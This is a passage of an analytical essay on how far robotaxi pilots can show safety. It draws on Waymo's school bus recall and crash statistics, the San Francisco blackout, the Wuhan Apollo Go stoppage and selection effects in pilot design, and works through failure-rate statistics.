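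Waymo's filing gives another reason to think the fix covered only part of the problem. Its engineers found the August fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing school buses. An increase implies that some cars had already been passing buses, presumably for other reasons, which could have remained after the fix.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymos to formally review whether the company's fix was adequate. Claims Journal reported that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The exact number is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. If the agency's total includes the 12 citations Waymo acknowledged from before the fix was complete, at least 13 incidents must have happened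 afterward.

The cars did not necessarily get worse. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete. The period after the fix was much longer, and the fleet was growing. Reporting may also have improved once school districts knew what to look for. Even if the fix cut violations per mile by more than half, most violations could still have happened after it. But the fix would then be less complete than the recall suggested, and the query has not yet established what caused the later cases.

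Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no school bus citations since March 2026, which St-Pierre (2026) also reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. This may well reflect real progress, and it does not contradict the agency, because the later incidents could all have happened between November and March. But Waymo receives a citation only when a camera or witness catches a violation and an authority decides to issue one. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A better measure would be how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met and what share they passed. The cars' sensors should make it possible to count both.

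### The crash record

Potter reports Waymo's claim that, over its driverless miles, its cars have had 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians when it announced the school bus recall. The 95 percent claim was in the news by September 2026. At the pace NHTSA gave in 2025, the fleet would have driven more than 200 million miles by then, and probably a good deal more, since it had grown.

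To make such comparisons, Waymo counts its crashes at each level of severity and divides each count by its driverless miles. It uses police crash reports and traffic counts to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed in the same areas. It adjusts for minor crashes that nobody reports and for its cars spending more time than the average driver on busy city streets.

The comparison with human drivers is open to several objections. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and many people in old cars without automatic emergency braking. A sober professional in a new car would be a harder standard, and arguably the right one for a taxi. The adjustment for unreported crashes is also uncertain, although this matters less for serious crashes, which the police usually record. Waymo's researchers chose the method themselves, and the comparisons they published up to 2025 covered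 surface streets, so the results don't apply to freeways. Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Cruise, has argued that robotaxis have driven far too few miles to support claims about deaths in particular.

These objections could shrink Waymo's advantage considerably, but they probably can't eliminate it. If the fleet were really no safer than human drivers, Waymo would have to be overstating the human injury-crash rate more than fivefold to get the 82 percent figure. For serious crashes, it would have to be overstating the human rate twentyfold.

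This record is consistent with the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or from the autumn incidents in closed lanes, so they add nothing to its crash rate. The cars that stalled at junctions during San Francisco's blackout do not add to it either. Even if one of these failures began to cause crashes, the effect might be hard to see in the average. The 12 school bus citations in the recall came over about seven weeks, in which the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A failure that rare can be dangerous to a child in front of the bus and still barely change a fleet-wide figure.

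Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers can also set too low a standard. In the Austin incident of January 12, five human drivers passed the same school bus. Waymo may have been right that its cars handled school buses better than people do, and its safety board considered how often people pass them before deciding on the recall. But Waymo can correct all its cars at once, which nobody can do with human drivers, and Texas law does not excuse a failure to stop because other vehicles also failed to stop.

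Waymo's expansion continued in the meantime. According to the company's *Advice Letter 0004*, the California DMV approved a larger operating area for Waymo's commercial service on November 21, 2025. That was four days after the school bus fix was complete, too soon to know whether it had worked. The state approved expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and Southern California in August 2026, between the two recalls for closed lanes.

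Waymo's crash record is a good reason to choose a Waymo over an average driver on city streets. But a regulator deciding whether to let the cars back onto freeways needs to know how often they enter a closed lane when they come to one, and can't learn that from safe miles driven elsewhere, however many there are.

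## Which failures can a small fleet not show?

Waymo's school bus fault led to about one traffic citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a company should expect to drive about 24 times the 50,000 test miles that California requires before its first citation. A pilot can miss failures this rare. Other failures happen only in large fleets, so driving a few cars for longer would not reveal them.

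### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose a fault has the same small chance, r, of causing a failure in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance of getting through one mile without a failure is 1 − r. For n miles it is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

P = 1 − e^(−rn)

where rn, the rate times the exposure, is the number of failures to expect. Here are the results for a fault that causes one failure in 500,000 miles on average:

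| Miles driven | Failures to expect | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 500,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1.5 million | 3 | 95% |
| 2 million | 4 | 98% |

A 100,000-mile pilot would probably miss this fault. If it did occur, engineers would probably have only one event to study, since the chance of two or more during the pilot is under 2 percent. But a fleet driving 2 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in mid-2025, would have the same failure about four times a week. The public might conclude that the cars had got worse, even though they hadn't changed.

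A company can improve its chances of detecting a fault without driving more miles by counting events more common than crashes. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, recommend tracking near misses. If the fault above caused 20 near misses for every crash, a near miss would occur every 25,000 miles on average, and a 100,000-mile pilot would have a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one. This works only if the company records near misses, and only for crashes that have milder versions.

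### What a clean record proves

When a pilot ends without a failure, the same formula shows how high the failure rate could still be. If the true rate is r failures per mile, the chance of a clean record over n miles is e^(−rn). Setting this chance to 5 percent gives rn = −ln 0.05, or 2.996, so r is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of a clean record would be below 5 percent. This makes 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It also works for trips or tasks.

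By this rule, 50,000 clean miles rule out only failure rates above about one in 17,000 miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

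That figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to test a claim about injuries. A large pilot can drive that far, but no pilot can drive far enough to test a claim about deaths.

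A commercial fleet can drive 275 million miles in about 16 months at the pace Waymo (2026) reported for February 2026, when its cars were driving over four million miles a week. But the cars are carrying the public during that time. Koopman and Wagner call this problem circular because only deployment can settle how safe the cars are, and the uncertainty is a reason not to deploy them. They would let a company go ahead on a reasonable expectation of safety, as long as its engineering is rigorous and it keeps looking for problems and responds to every incident.

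### Many rare faults, and software that keeps changing

Faults that each appear once in 100 million miles can still matter, because there may be many of them. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer that drives 10 million test miles, records 100 million miles of road data, and uses the recordings to build 10 billion miles of simulation. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 90 percent chance of being absent from the test drives and a 37 percent chance of being absent from the recordings. The simulation may also lack the event, since its engineers work from those recordings.

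Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a car has 1,000 different faults and each causes a failure once in 100 million miles. Together they cause a failure every 100,000 miles. Over 10 million test miles, the developer would see about 100 failures, caused by about 95 different faults. Fixing all 95 perfectly would prevent failures that were each unlikely to recur soon, and the other 905 faults would still cause a failure about every 110,000 miles.

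With 20 such faults instead of 1,000, the car would fail only once in 5 million miles, so the argument depends on how many there are. A pilot's log can give some idea of the number. If most failures are repeats, engineers have probably seen most of the faults that matter, but if nearly every failure is new, as in the example, many more remain to be found. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is the share of recorded failures whose kind has appeared only once. To use it, a company has to sort failures by cause.

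Testers can also stage rare events on a track or in simulation. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, warn that this can find many faults without making a car much safer. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 percent of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Ordinary driving tends to find the faults that cause failures most often first, but in their models neither method is always better. Passing a long list of staged tests also doesn't show how much risk is left unless the testers know how often each situation occurs on the road.

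Software updates weaken the evidence further. The calculations assume that the car stays the same, and Koopman and Wagner point out that no company could afford to collect all its road evidence again before each update. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and gets new software every month. Each version then drives about 17 million miles, and if it does so without a failure, that rules out only failure rates above about one in 6 million miles. That limit is useful for injuries but far too weak to support a claim about deaths.

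Some of the evidence from miles driven before a software update still applies afterward, because most updates leave most of the software unchanged. But a software release introduced the fault that led to Waymo's school bus citations, and miles driven before that release provided no evidence about it.

### How far prior evidence can help

Kalra and Paddock's figure is based only on the miles driven. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object that a developer usually knows something about its car before the road test begins, and they use Bayesian statistics to include that knowledge.

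In their example, the developer wants a car a hundred times safer than human drivers and is 90 percent confident, before the road test, that it has built one. The odds are therefore 9 to 1. To be cautious, Zhao and colleagues put all the remaining doubt on a car only just worse than a human driver, because that car would take the most clean miles to rule out. Each clean mile improves the odds slightly, and it takes 69 million to reach 19 to 1, which is 95 percent confidence. That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure.

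The same method can also raise the requirement. A developer that starts out 10 percent confident needs 476 million failure-free miles, while one that starts out 50 percent confident needs about 273 million, almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock calculated.

At the other extreme, a developer that is already 95 percent confident needs no road miles. The reply's argument therefore depends heavily on the evidence for that initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. If the backup doesn't rely on machine learning, engineers can check it with established methods. A backup that stays the same might also keep the car's overall failure rate fairly steady through updates, though changes to the main software can alter which mistakes the backup has to catch.

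These conditions are reasonable, but a company's confidence in its own product does not meet them. The method also still treats failures as independent, which is a problem when the backup is a system that stops the car. Such a backup is a good reason to expect few deaths, but many cars stopping at once can block a city's streets.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Waymo had 800 to 1,000 cars in the city, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026).

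A Waymo treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. The delayed answers added to the congestion. Some cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and others had to swerve around them.

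Waymo's Chinmay Jain testified that the cars worked fairly well at first, but that the trouble grew as the outage continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Waymo says it introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and that they worked well in smaller outages. That is plausible, because with a few dozen cars on the road, asking a person takes a few seconds and may prevent a crash. Waymo kept the checks as its fleet grew, and they became one of the causes of the jam.

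The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. At a hearing in January, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). San Francisco told the state regulator of three events that directly affected the fire department's response, but said it could not give a full picture from its own records.

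Under the three questions used here, the pilot was too small to show the backlog, but the conditions that led to it were observable. Waymo knew that its cars sent requests for help at dark traffic signals, and it could count those requests. San Francisco officials had also asked in 2023 what robotaxis would do in a power cut. People could therefore work out that a jam was possible without having seen one.

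The pilot's chance of experiencing a blackout also depended more on how long it ran than on how many cars it had. Suppose an outage this large hits a city once every ten years. A one-year pilot then has about a 10 percent chance of experiencing one, whether it has five cars or five thousand. Exposure to failures like this is better measured in outages than in miles. A small fleet that did experience an outage might get through it easily, leaving the company more confident than it should be.

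### Why eight people can be enough, and then far too few

A simple calculation shows how that can happen. The number of remote staff a fleet needs, if they are busy every second, is

staff = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

All the figures in this table are invented. Each request takes 30 seconds, and a car makes one request an hour on an ordinary day and twenty an hour in a blackout.

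| Fleet | Conditions | Requests per hour | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cars | Ordinary day | 50 | Fewer than 1 |
| 50 cars | Blackout | 1,000 | About 8 |
| 1,000 cars | Ordinary day | 1,000 | About 8 |
| 1,000 cars | Blackout | 20,000 | About 167 |

A pilot with eight people on shift would get through the blackout with fairly short waits. The same eight people could also run the commercial fleet of 1,000 cars on an ordinary day, which a manager might reasonably see as progress. But in a blackout they could answer only 960 requests an hour, about one for each car. Since a car drives for only about three minutes before it needs another answer, it would stand still around 95 percent of the time.

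Response times in the pilot would give little warning of a staff shortage. Waits stay short until there are too few staff, then rise steeply, so a company could add hundreds of cars and see almost no change in waits until an unusual day.

Waymo actually had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. Some of them belong to a team that also deals with collisions and the police, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, 70 people could have handled them all in about 50 minutes.

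That suggests the total number of checks wasn't the whole problem, assuming staffing in December was similar. The requests may have come in a short burst, or each may have taken much longer than 30 seconds. The 7,000 also includes only crossings that cars completed.

Poor management of the queue is another possibility. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, writes in his commentary *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has seen weak systems for sorting and assigning these requests elsewhere in the industry. He also noticed that some of the Waymos were blocking each other. If the car at the front of a line is waiting for an answer, helping the cars behind it first won't get them moving. Staff who handle each car separately may not see this, and each blocked car can produce further requests. Smith presents this as speculation, and Waymo has not published enough about the queue to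 test it.

Smith also questions whether a car should count as Level 4 if it waits for help in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop. He says Level 3 would arguably be more accurate. Either way, the cars relied on people more than was apparent on an ordinary day, and a well-staffed pilot can hide this reliance.

Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In the invented example, cutting requests from twenty an hour to one would help as much as hiring 159 people. But fewer people would then check the cars' decisions at dark junctions, so a mistake in the new software could repeat at every one of them. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures, and SFCTA reported that the company and the city agreed first responders were having to move too many stalled cars. Waymo had another traffic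 breakdown on July 4, 2026, and KQED reported that a city supervisor had sent a letter of inquiry about it.

### The Wuhan stoppage

Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had about 1,000 cars in Wuhan, China. On the evening of March 31, 2026, many of them stopped in the road. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

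A passenger named Lu was stuck for nearly two hours on an elevated ring road with trucks passing on both sides. He told City News Service that his calls to the car's emergency line kept getting cut off (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). Another passenger reached customer service after a long wait, but nobody came for an hour and a half. Police reported no injuries, although *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* (Smy, 2026) mentions at least three road accidents linked to the stoppage.

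Neither Baidu nor the government had explained the cause by late July. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost their connection to Baidu's central systems and that the driving software had not failed. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, quotes him as saying the cars should ideally have pulled over. An automated message in Lu's car gave a "network issue" as the cause, which fits Zhu's explanation but doesn't prove it.

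By October 2025, Apollo Go had driven more than 140 million kilometres (about 87 million miles) without a safety operator. That is strong evidence about failures that affect one car at a time, but weak evidence about failures of a shared server or network, because a thousand cars using the same server for an hour count as only one test of it.

Baidu may have had an earlier warning. Smy reports a similar stoppage in late 2024 that also led to a suspension, but The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) attributes the pause in permits at that time to protests by Wuhan residents who feared for taxi drivers' jobs. If the earlier stoppage did happen, Baidu may have seen this failure and left it unfixed. There was certainly a warning from elsewhere, since Cruise's cars had stalled together in San Francisco in 2022 after losing contact with the company.

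In April 2026 Chinese regulators told cities with robotaxis to review the safety of those services, and stopped issuing new permits. The freeze kept companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting tests or entering new cities. Because it limited fleet size, it was better suited to failures that appear only in larger fleets than California's rules, which do not treat a larger fleet as a new condition to test.

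The national review ended in late June, and by July 24 regulators had resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to the developer Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. By August 3, Apollo Go was carrying passengers again in parts of Wuhan after a pause of about four months, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). In October, the carmaker Xpeng received permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

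Regulators may know what caused the failure in Wuhan and may have checked that other companies are not exposed to it. But because the cause has not been published, outside engineers cannot tell whether the review addressed it, and companies abroad that depend on similar connections can learn only from the symptoms.

### Load tests and outage drills

Both companies could have looked for these failures without putting a thousand cars on the road. For San Francisco, Waymo could have run a load test in which simulated cars send requests to the real queue and real staff answer them. Testers would raise the number of requests until waits became unacceptable, then compare that number with how many requests a blackout would produce. The simulation should include cars that block one another, or it would miss the kind of gridlock Smith describes, and people should call the emergency hotline during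 the test.

A pilot can run a version of this test if it reduces its staffing. In the invented example, the commercial fleet had one remote assistant for every 125 cars. A 50-car pilot could match that ratio by putting one assistant on shift and adding requests from 75 simulated cars, then raise the rate to twenty requests per car per hour. The assistant could answer only 120 of the 2,500 requests in the first hour, and the problem would be obvious within minutes. The real cars should have safety drivers on board or be on a closed site during the test, since some will be left waiting.

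If Zhu is right about the connection, one car would have been enough to reveal the most dangerous part of the Wuhan failure. Engineers could have cut the car's link to the company on a closed road and watched whether it pulled over or stopped in its lane. The larger fleet only increased the number of cars that behaved this way. Engineers would also have needed to test the emergency line with the main system switched off, because a line that depends on that system can't help a passenger on an elevated road when the system fails.

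A clean disconnection is the easiest case, though. Links can also slow down, drop and return, or fail for only some cars. In Wuhan, the reported number of stalled cars was only about a tenth of the local fleet. Fallback systems can fail too, as the anonymous letter about Cruise alleged. A useful drill would include partial failures and end with the whole group reconnecting at once, since help requests from a hundred cars in the same minute could overload a system that has just recovered.

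## How did the choice of places, hours and riders shape the results?

Even a long pilot can miss a failure if the vehicles drive where or when that failure rarely happens. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a bias that arises because the pilot's conditions differ from those of later use. Four choices can cause it: where the vehicles drive, at what hours and in what weather, whom they carry, and who agrees to host them.

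### San Francisco and the Phoenix suburbs

In October 2017 Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, published figures on how often the company's test cars met difficult situations in two places. A safety report by General Motors, which owned Cruise, gives rates for six of these situations per 1,000 miles of automated driving.

| Situation | Phoenix suburbs | San Francisco | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 919 | 1,462 | 1.6 |
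| Lane change | 143 | 772 | 5.4 |
| Construction blocking the lane | 10 | 184 | 19.1 |
| Passing in the opposing lane | 17 | 422 | 24.3 |
| Navigating construction | 4 | 152 | 39.4 |
| Emergency vehicle | 6 | 270 | 46.6 |

The San Francisco cars had to predict 32 times as many possible interactions on average, according to the report, which gives no separate count for cyclists.

To see what such a difference does to a pilot's results, multiply each encounter rate by the chance that the software fails in that kind of encounter, and add up the products:

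R = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + e₃p₃ + …

R is the expected number of failures per mile, each e is the number of encounters of one kind per mile, and each p is the chance of failure in one of those encounters. The next table uses Cruise's encounter rates for three situations and invented chances of failure.

| Situation | Chance of failure | Failures per million miles, Phoenix suburbs | Failures per million miles, San Francisco |
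|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 15 |
| Navigating construction | 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 152 |
| Emergency vehicle | 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 270 |
| Total | | 19 | 437 |

The same software would fail 23 times as often after moving from the suburbs to San Francisco. The engineers' priorities would also be wrong, because a sensible team in the suburbs would work first on left turns, which cause nearly half of the failures there but about 3 percent in San Francisco.

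Cruise stood to benefit from this comparison. Vogt made it while criticising rivals such as Waymo, which did much of its Californian testing near its suburban offices, according to Government Technology's *SF Traffic May Actually Benefit Self-Driving Car Testing*. Cruise also looked worse than Waymo on disengagements, the measure that outsiders used most. Claims Journal (2018) reported 0.8 per 1,000 miles for General Motors and 0.18 for Waymo in the year to November 2017. All six situations compared are more common in San Francisco, and a list that included fast suburban junctions might have looked different. General Motors also doesn't define an encounter. At its figure of 270 per 1,000 miles, a car would meet an emergency vehicle every 3.7 miles, so the count may include parked police cars that needed no response.

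Crash statistics suggest a smaller gap between the cities. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 2.04 crashes with injuries per million miles in Phoenix and 7.91 in San Francisco, almost four times as many. The rates for its own cars are 0.58 and 0.88, so they differ less between the two cities than the human rates do. But injury rates don't count incidents in which a car blocks a fire engine, and the number of emergency vehicles matters most for that kind of failure.

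### Night and rain

Cruise's first paid driverless rides ran only at night, which kept most school buses and the whole evening rush hour out of the results. But night driving has its own risks. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that between midnight and 4 a.m., human drivers in four of its markets crash two to five times as often per mile as they do on average. At weekends the range is 2.5 to 6 times.

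Some of those drivers crash because they are drunk or exhausted. A robotaxi is never either, but it has to share the road with drivers who are. A night-only pilot can therefore provide good evidence about how a robotaxi handles drunk drivers, but almost none about how it handles children getting off a bus.

Rain is a clearer case, because companies often respond to it by taking their cars off the road. In April 2026, floodwater swept away an empty Waymo in San Antonio, which led to a recall that spring. As a temporary measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, The Next Web reported on May 12 in *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). On May 20, another empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and got stuck, and the company halted service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over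 Flood Risk*.

In November Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during heavy rain and flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Five days later it paused rides there again ahead of forecast storms (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

These suspensions protect people, but they also change the statistics. Suppose a fleet has 10 failures per million miles in ordinary weather and 200 in heavy rain. If it drives in all weather, and 2 percent of its miles are in heavy rain, it has 13.8 failures per million miles. If it stops for heavy rain, it has 10. The rate falls by more than a quarter without any change to the software, and the company learns nothing more about how its cars handle heavy rain. The Charlotte shuttle's log also lacked data on the conditions in which service was suspended.

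A suspension also works only if the company anticipates the weather. The car that got stuck on May 20 encountered a condition that the new limits should have kept it away from.

### The early riders

Until 2017, almost everyone who rode in Waymo's test cars was an employee or a contractor, according to Gardner Business Media's *Waymo Signs Up Consumers to Sample Self-Driving Cars*. That April, the company invited people around Phoenix to apply for free rides as "early riders" and planned to admit hundreds. Vanian (2022) reported in *Why Cruise's self-driving cars are still in first gear* that Cruise also tried its driverless service on employees before the public.

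Waymo (2017) said it wanted to learn where people would go, how they would communicate with the car, and what information and controls they would want inside. Volunteers can answer much of that. They also chose where to take the vans, including to schools, doctors, shopping centres and bars. Those trips are a better sample of city life than an engineer's test loop. The households included people aged 9 to 69, and some could not drive.

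But according to Waymo (2018), all of them had said they wanted to try self-driving technology. Someone who applied to take part and rides free may not complain about a detour or a clumsy drop-off, while a paying passenger who is late for work probably will. Early riders also got a lot of practice. Two riders interviewed by Business Insider had taken more than 100 rides between them, enough to learn where the van usually stopped and to walk there. A low rate of complaints from experienced enthusiasts is weak evidence about first-time riders.

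Waymo's early riders could not speak freely because they had signed non-disclosure agreements, which Business Insider describes as strict. Waymo still required such agreements in 2019, when it offered rides without a safety driver to a few hundred of these riders, according to Gardner Business Media's *Waymo Confirms Driverless Rides*. In 2022, its "trusted testers" in Phoenix could not post about their rides or discuss them with journalists, The Robot Report wrote. Waymo itself released a video of early riders' reactions, which Digital Trends' *Watch how folks react during rides in Waymo's driverless cars* called "an upbeat affair".

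Under the agreements, early riders could still report failures to Waymo, but outsiders could not check for them. In 2021, after the service had opened to the public, a passenger in Chandler filmed his minivan stuck beside traffic cones. An early rider would probably have broken the agreement by posting the same video.

The two riders told Business Insider that the vans were surprisingly nice and disengagements were rare, though they wanted much more improvement before giving up their own cars. Their accounts suggest there may have been little to hide, but two people's memories aren't enough to establish that.

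### Who agrees to host a pilot

The best measurement of how much willing hosts can distort results comes from energy conservation. Opower, an American company, mailed households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. By February 2013, utilities had tested the letters in 111 randomised experiments covering 8.6 million households. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used results from the first ten sites to predict those at the next 101, then compared the predictions with the actual results.

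The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7 percent at the first ten sites and by 1.26 percent on average at the later ones. Allcott had detailed data on 508,000 households from the early sites, so he could adjust for differences such as house size and electric heating. His adjusted predictions were still 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high, or between a third and a half of the true effect. For a national programme, they would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

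This can happen without anyone cheating. Opower's founders started with people they knew and talked to 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more eager to join, and their customers responded more to the letters. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users, who had the most to save. Starting where a programme works best is a rational way to use limited money, as Allcott points out, but it makes the early results a poor forecast of later ones.

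Denver's 2019 shuttle ran on a one-mile loop past the North American headquarters of its maker, EasyMile, which discounted the lease. A property developer on the route contributed cash. The transit agency left out a busy road with a 45-mile-per-hour limit because of the risk, according to the National Academies' *LSAV Mini Case Studies* (an LSAV is a low-speed automated vehicle). Each decision was reasonable, but a city without a shuttle maker's headquarters nearby will probably wait longer for repairs, and it may not be able to route shuttles around its busy roads.

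The mechanism behind Allcott's bias also applies to vehicles. If hosts volunteer for reasons connected with how well the system will do, adding more volunteers doesn't remove the bias, and in Opower's case ten sites across the country were not enough. The size of the bias doesn't carry over, because Opower's letters hardly varied from one site to the next, while driving software changes every few weeks and failure rates can differ between cities by much more than half.

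Allcott also describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation to clear a neck artery. The trials admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation did well, and its use nearly doubled. Researchers then found significantly higher death rates at hospitals that had not been in the trials.

The choice of state can also affect how much the public sees. Claims Journal reported that other states had attracted testing by not requiring reports like California's. In 2017 Waymo drove about 2 million test miles, but only 352,000 automated miles in California, where it had almost halved its driving. Its widely quoted disengagement rate, which came from the California reports, therefore covered less than a fifth of its testing.

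### Starting in the hard place

Vogt drew the opposite lesson from his figures, that a company should begin where driving is hardest. DeBord's *GM is testing its autonomous cars* quotes a post in which Vogt wrote that software developed in the suburbs would need "a complete tear-up" to work in a dense city.

The arithmetic supports him on finding faults. If the software mishandles one emergency vehicle in 1,000, a 50,000-mile pilot in San Francisco should produce about 13 such failures. The same pilot in the Phoenix suburbs would have a 26 percent chance of producing any.

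But starting in a difficult place biases the failure rate upwards. Anyone who used Cruise's San Francisco disengagements to predict its performance in a suburb would probably have expected too many. Waymo's disengagement rate was less than a quarter of Cruise's. Cruise's cars had to change lanes more than five times as often in San Francisco as in suburban Phoenix, so different streets might explain some or all of the gap between the companies, but the published figures don't show how much. Places are also difficult in different ways. A car that has mastered getting around double-parked trucks at 20 miles per hour has had little practice at crossing a six-lane road where traffic moves at 50.

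Starting in hard conditions also exposes more people to software that is still poor. The evidence on this from 2017 is thin. By early October, Cruise had reported 12 crashes in California that year, all minor, and Waymo had reported three. But Cruise had permits for 105 cars there and Waymo for 25, so the number of crashes per permitted car was nearly equal, although many of Cruise's cars were recent additions.

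Waymo started in the suburbs, where its early software could do less harm, but gathered its evidence about San Francisco in the city itself. Before offering driverless rides there, it drove more than 2.7 million miles in the city with safety drivers, by day and night and in varied weather, according to Waymo (2022). That is 54 times California's minimum. This doesn't prove Vogt wrong about the tear-up, though, because Waymo was introducing a new generation of its technology during those same miles.

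### Carrying results to a new city

Repeating millions of miles of driving in every city is expensive, so a company might reweight its pilot results instead. It would count how often each situation occurs in the new city, then put those counts and the failure chances from the pilot into the formula above. It can collect the counts before the service opens, using cars driven by people.

Predicting failures from a pilot requires a log of every encounter, including the thousands in which nothing went wrong. Most logs include an encounter only if something failed. A record of three blocked fire engines is of little use unless someone also knows whether the cars met 30 fire engines or 30,000. The company also needs the hour, weather, road type and software version for each encounter, and a list of the hours when it suspended service and why.

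Public figures fall well short of that. Waymo publishes its driverless miles by city, and 89 percent of the 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026 come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. A fleet-wide average therefore mostly reflects driving in those three places. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* notes that Waymo stopped disclosing local trip numbers for San Francisco in 2025.

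A pilot without failures may still support only a weak prediction about another city. At Cruise's encounter rate around Phoenix, a car would meet about 300 emergency vehicles in 50,000 miles. If it handled them all correctly, the rule of three would put the chance of failure below 1 percent per encounter, with about 95 percent confidence. At San Francisco's higher encounter rate, a 1 percent chance would mean a failure every 370 miles, which the suburban pilot can't rule out.

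If the cars never met a condition, the pilot puts no upper limit on their failure rate in that condition, because the rule of three would divide by zero. Allcott uses the term external overlap for the requirement that every kind of case in the target population must have had some chance of being in the sample. Without this overlap, no statistical adjustment can show how cars tested only at night would handle school buses, or how a shuttle that stays in its garage when it rains would handle rain.

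Reweighting can also go wrong when the condition did occur, because nobody may have recorded the important difference. The later Opower sites had more homes with electric heating, which saved more. Adjusting for this raised one of Allcott's savings predictions from about 1.7 percent to 1.9 percent, further from the true figure of 1.26 percent. Similarly, a fire engine on a wide suburban road and one on a narrow street with cars parked on both sides would each count as one emergency vehicle, though the second is much harder to make way for.

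Recording more detail about each situation helps until there are too few examples of each combination of features. Ten yes-or-no features, such as rain, darkness and a blocked lane, make 1,024 possible combinations, and most of them may never occur during a pilot. In April 2022, a Cruise car held up a fire engine that was using the opposite lane to pass a garbage truck. A log could contain hundreds of fire engines and hundreds of garbage trucks but no case of the two together.

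## Who decided that a pilot had succeeded, and on what evidence?

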